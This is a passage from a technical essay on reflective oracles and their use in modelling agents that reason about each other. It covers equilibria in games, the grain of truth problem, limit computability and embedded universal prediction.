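Perdomo's efficient method doesn't conflict with this result. His forecasts are single numbers, while Hazan and Kakade let the number of outcomes grow. Their theorem also concerns forecasters that must work for every possible reaction. If a known reaction always brings two forecasts closer together by at least some fixed factor, as on the bridge, repeated re-estimation finds the fixed point quickly, however many numbers the forecast contains.

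Games also show the benefit of the extra computation. If players reply to randomised calibrated forecasts, only their average play settles into a correlated equilibrium, in which the players' moves may depend on each other as if they followed a shared signal. If they reply to Foster and Hart's deterministic forecasts, they play close to a Nash equilibrium in almost every round.

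## Can an evaluator answer questions about agents that consult it?

Suppose two programs play matching pennies. Each shows heads or tails, and the first wins if they match and the second wins if they differ. Each program has the other's full source code and unlimited time. If each tries to predict the other's move by simulating it, the first simulates the second simulating the first without end, so neither finishes.

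Consulting an unbounded evaluator doesn't obviously help, because the evaluator then has to judge agents whose actions depend on its answers. A program can request a prediction of its own output from the evaluator and then output the opposite, so any definite answer is wrong. Halting oracles fail in the same way on programs that consult them, and so do stronger oracles.

### Random answers at the boundary

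Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, escape the contradiction by letting the oracle answer some questions at random. They consider machines that can flip coins, consult an oracle O, and output 1 or 0. A question to O names a machine M and a number p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability above or below p. If M always halts, a reflective oracle follows these rules:

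- If the probability is greater than p, O always answers "above".
- If the probability is less than p, O always answers "below".
- If the probability is exactly p, O may give either answer, or pick one at random with fixed odds.

M can consult O too, even about itself, and each call draws a fresh answer.

The contrary machine asks O whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above or below p = 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is "above" and 1 if it is "below". If O answers "above" with probability r, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. If r were more than 1/2, then 1 − r would be less than 1/2, so O would always have to answer "below", and r would be 0. If r were less than 1/2, O would always have to answer "above", and r would be 1. Only r = 1/2 is consistent, so every reflective oracle answers this question with a fair coin flip.

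Other machines that ask about themselves lead to different odds:

| Machine | Possible chances of "above" |
|---|---|
| Contrary, asking about p = 0.5 | 0.5 only |
| Contrary, asking about p = 0.7 | 0.3 only |
| Compliant (outputs 1 if the answer is "above"), asking about p = 0.5 | 0, 0.5 or 1 |

The compliant machine resembles the bank run, where several forecasts come true. The contrary reaction had no correct forecast. The contrary machine differs from that reaction because it can compare probabilities only by querying O, whose answer may be random when the probabilities are exactly equal. The machine therefore can't respond in a definite way to a probability of exactly one half.

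Suppose the program in the reactive bet outputs 1 or 0 instead of halting or looping, and the agent takes its bet from O. The program's copy of the agent calls O separately and gets its own random answer, so the agent wins half the time.

Some machines may never halt. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. O then answers as if the probability of a 1 were some fixed number q between 0.3 and 0.5, in effect splitting the remaining 0.2 between the two outputs. A machine can find q to any accuracy by binary search.

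### Why such an oracle exists

The existence proof extends the fixed-point argument for public forecasts. That argument failed for the contrary reaction because the outcome jumped at one half. Here the rules allow any probability of "above" at the jump, which fills the gap.

Fallenstein and colleagues use two infinite lists. The first gives a chance of "above" for every question, and the second gives a chance of outputting 1 for every machine at every stage of its computation. They revise the lists together:

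1. A question's chance of "above" becomes 1 if the machine's listed chance is greater than p, and 0 if it is less. If the two are equal, any value from 0 to 1 will do.
2. A machine's chance of outputting 1 becomes the chance listed for the stage it reaches one step later. If the step is a coin flip or a call to O, the new value is the average over the possible results. A machine that has just output 1 gets the value 1, and one that has just output 0 gets the value 0.

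Any pair of lists that is a valid revision of itself describes a reflective oracle. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a pair exists but doesn't provide a way to find one.

### Agents inside each other's worlds

With a reflective oracle, agents can treat one another as ordinary parts of the environment. Suppose an agent has two actions, A and B, with rewards between 0 and 1. A machine E simulates the world once with each action, obtains rewards a and b, and outputs 1 with probability

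$$\frac{a-b+1}{2}$$

The agent asks O whether E outputs 1 with probability above or below p = 1/2. It takes A if the answer is "above" and B if it is "below". If A is worth 0.80 on average and B is worth 0.70, E outputs 1 with probability 0.55, so O answers "above" and the agent takes A.

The simulated world can contain other agents of the same kind. Each of them makes only one call to O, so the simulation finishes. Ties made exact optimality harder to compute for AIXI, but they aren't a problem here because if A and B are equally good, O may give either answer and the agent still takes a best action. An agent with more than two actions compares each one in turn with the best so far.

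In matching pennies, the first player wins if the coins match and the second wins if they differ. Suppose O's answers made the second player show heads 60% of the time. The first player would do better with heads, so O's answers would make the first player always show heads. The second player would then do better with tails, so O's answers would make the second player always show tails, which contradicts the 60%. The only consistent probability of heads is one half for each player.

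These odds are also the game's Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium of a game has a reflective oracle that produces it. Game theory usually assumes that players can randomise, but here the randomness comes from O's answers.

Since a game can have several equilibria, the choice of O can affect what the agents do. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each gets a reward of 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. This game has three equilibria: both keep left, both keep right, or each picks a side at random. Even someone who knows the road and both drivers' programs can't predict what the drivers will do without knowing which reflective oracle they consult. If one driver consults the "left" oracle and the other the "right" oracle, they always crash.

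### A learner whose hypotheses include learners like itself

Those agents already know the game and each other's programs. An agent that has to learn these things needs a class of hypotheses that includes the other agents. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that the players of an infinitely repeated game come close to a Nash equilibrium if each replies optimally to its beliefs and gives positive weight to the strategies the others actually use. They called this weight a grain of truth.

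The condition is hard to meet when all the players are Bayesian, because the best reply to a class of strategies usually lies outside the class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small exception from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The class contains the strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. The best reply to any mixture of these strategies is also in the class. This is no longer true if we add the strategy of copying the other player's last move.

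Leike and colleagues obtain a much larger class by taking every machine that can consult a fixed reflective oracle, O. Solomonoff's class had to include predictors that may stop producing output, but here O's answers supply the missing probabilities for any machine that may run forever. A machine with access to O can compute a Bayesian mixture over the whole completed class, so the mixture belongs to that class, and so does an agent that acts optimally under it.

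Putnam's construction no longer rules this out. Suppose a machine queries O to find whether the mixture's forecast of a 1 is above or below one half, and outputs the bit that is less likely according to the answer. The machine belongs to the class, so the mixture's forecasts converge to the machine's true probabilities. But whenever the forecast differs from one half, the machine's next bit is certain, and the mixture gives that bit a probability below one half. So, with probability 1, the forecast eventually equals one half exactly and the machine outputs coin flips.

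A grain of truth doesn't guarantee good play if the agents also have to learn the game. Leike and colleagues consider two Bayesian agents playing matching pennies without knowing the rules. One repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always shows heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third, so each could do better by changing its strategy. But neither ever changes if both have dogmatic priors, which make them expect severe punishment for any change. Agents that use Thompson sampling explore enough to avoid this problem. In any computable game, the probability that such an agent is within ε of its best reply converges to 1.

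Bayesian agents do not need this exploration if the players know the game. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) prove this for infinitely repeated games in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, filling a gap in the 2016 paper. They also extend reflective oracles to machines with more than two outputs and construct a class that contains Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own actions.

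Their result has to avoid an earlier impossibility theorem. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that if the rewards in a game like matching pennies are changed by small random amounts, rational players almost surely fail to learn to predict each other. Such players randomise only when two actions have exactly equal values, which the random changes make almost impossible. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their class doesn't allow arbitrary changes of this kind. O's answers about machines that run forever also affect the mixture, and can make the two values exactly equal.

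### Computable only in the limit

No reflective oracle is computable. Suppose a program could compute, to within 1/3, the probability that a reflective oracle O answers "above" to any question. A machine could then use the program to estimate this probability for the question of whether the machine itself outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. It would output 0 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. This machine always halts and is deterministic, so O must give one answer about it with certainty. The estimate is accurate enough to identify that answer, and the machine's output makes the answer false, which is a contradiction.

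Some reflective oracle is limit computable, however. Leike and colleagues construct one by searching through partial oracles. At level k, a partial oracle covers only the first k questions, and each chance of "above" is a multiple of $2^{-k}$. The search works as follows:

1. Run the machines in the first k questions for k steps each, using the partial oracle's answers.
2. Reject the partial oracle if it contradicts what the machines have already done. For example, a machine may already have output 1 with probability above p, although the partial oracle doesn't always answer "above".
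3. If it passes, adjust its answers slightly, add the next question, and test the result at level k + 1.
4. If no extension passes, go back and try another partial oracle.

The search never runs out of candidates, because a true reflective oracle exists and its rounded answers pass at every level. Each level has finitely many candidates, so the search eventually settles on one. But level $k$ has $(2^k+1)^k$ candidates, which is about $10^{30}$ at level 10. No program can compute in advance how long each level will take to settle, since that would make the oracle computable. An agent that stops the search at a deadline therefore has no bound on the error in its answers.

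### Why it doesn't settle the open bet

Asking a reflective oracle O whether a program halts may not settle an open bet. Let a machine run the program and output 1 if it halts, and ask O about this machine with p = 1/2. If the program halts, O always answers "above". If it never halts, the machine outputs nothing, and O may give any answer. So "below" shows that the program never halts, but O can answer "above" in either case.

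Leike and colleagues prove that no other way of using the oracle to decide halting works for every reflective oracle. If some procedure did, it would work for their limit-computable oracle, and a machine could use the halting verdicts to compute the limit of the search. The machine could then calculate the odds of O's answer about the machine's own behavior without asking O, and do the opposite of the likelier answer. This is a contradiction, as in the proof that O is not computable.

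A call to O gives much less information than those odds would. When the contrary machine queries O about itself, it gets the result of a single coin flip, and its own output becomes equally random. Leike and colleagues conclude that the random answers remove enough information to prevent a machine from deciding the halting problem.

This proof covers every limit-computable reflective oracle, but not every reflective oracle. If a machine runs forever on every input, the rules do not constrain O's answers about it. Wyeth and colleagues show that we can fix those answers however we like and still complete the rest of the oracle consistently. If we set them to the verdicts on all open bets, the resulting reflective oracle decides halting, but it is not limit computable.

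### Learning part of a pattern

Kusum uses the mixture over oracle machines, written $\xi^O$, to study patterns that cover only part of a sequence. Suppose every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed in 2011 that the ordinary Solomonoff prior M can fail to learn this pattern. They used M's own forecasts to choose the odd bits, so that M keeps returning to forecasts that leave some fixed amount of doubt about the even ones. (If the forecasts are rescaled to add up to one, M does learn the pattern.)

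$\xi^O$ always learns to predict the even bits, because its class contains hypotheses built from its own forecasts. One such hypothesis copies $\xi^O$'s forecasts for the odd bits and predicts the even bits correctly with certainty. It has the same log loss as $\xi^O$ on the odd bits and none on the even bits, so all of $\xi^O$'s regret comes from the even bits. If the hypothesis has a weight of $2^{-20}$, $\xi^O$'s total log loss on the even bits is at most 20 bits, even over an infinite future. Its probability for the correct even bit must therefore converge to 1, whatever the odd bits are.

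The method also works for rules that only limit the probability of the next bit. Suppose the source obeys a rule that the chance of a 1 always lies between 0.6 and 0.8. Moving each forecast outside this range to the nearest endpoint gives another hypothesis in the class. If that hypothesis again has weight $2^{-20}$, the expected sum of the squared distances of $\xi^O$'s forecasts from the range is at most about 6.9.

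$\xi^O$ is also calibrated on every sequence, provided that the test gives similar weights to similar forecasts. Suppose the forecast was near 0.3 infinitely often, and 40% of the bits it was forecasting were 1s. A hypothesis that raised those forecasts slightly would gain a little on average, so its advantage over $\xi^O$ would grow without limit. The regret bound rules this out.

Kusum also constructs an equally universal predictor whose forecasts are enough to compute every hypothesis in the class. Its forecast after each of the openings 0, 10, 110 and so on encodes one probability from one of the hypotheses. Any sequence begins with at most one of these openings, so the encoding adds at most about 1.6 bits to the total log loss.

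### An oracle about a single predictor

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* criticises reflective oracles for arbitrarily distributing the probability of computations that never end. Programs that never output anything can then influence a forecast in ways unrelated to their simplicity. The mixture still converges to the truth in computable environments, but its early forecasts may depend on these arbitrary choices.

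The paper proposes an oracle that answers questions about only one predictor, which is a mixture over machines that can query the oracle about the predictor's forecasts. As in the Solomonoff prior, machines that run forever without printing the next bit contribute nothing to that bit's probability. Another fixed-point argument shows that such a predictor exists.

The change has drawbacks. All agents that use the oracle must share one prior, while a reflective oracle allows different priors. A machine must also fix a limit on its number of calls before it produces each bit, so the agents can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. It is still unknown whether the prior determines the predictor uniquely.

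The agents in this framework predict their own actions along with everything else, which can change their choices. Suppose an agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. The agents that Fallenstein and colleagues describe change their own action in the simulation but leave the copy's action as it was, so they defect. An agent that treats its own action as evidence about the copy's action expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates. Even if an evaluator makes consistent predictions about agents that consult it, its verdicts on their actions also depend on which of these methods it uses.

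### Agents with a deadline

No polynomial-time program can replace a reflective oracle, because every reflective oracle settles the timed bet in a single call. The agent asks about a machine that runs the given program for $2^n$ steps and outputs 1 if the program halts in that time and 0 if it doesn't. This machine always finishes, so the oracle's answer is always right.

The problem would still be hard if the questions were restricted to fast machines. We can ask about two agents that play a game and find the probability of each action, and these probabilities form a Nash equilibrium. A polynomial-time program that answered such questions for every two-player game would therefore let us solve every problem in PPAD, as would the general calibrated forecaster that Hazan and Kakade considered.

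Agents that approximate the oracle also need to agree on the approximation. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that all players use the same reflective oracle, though they suggest it may suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The limiting search doesn't guarantee agreement before it settles. If two drivers run the same search but stop at different stages, their answers may lead one to keep left and the other to keep right.
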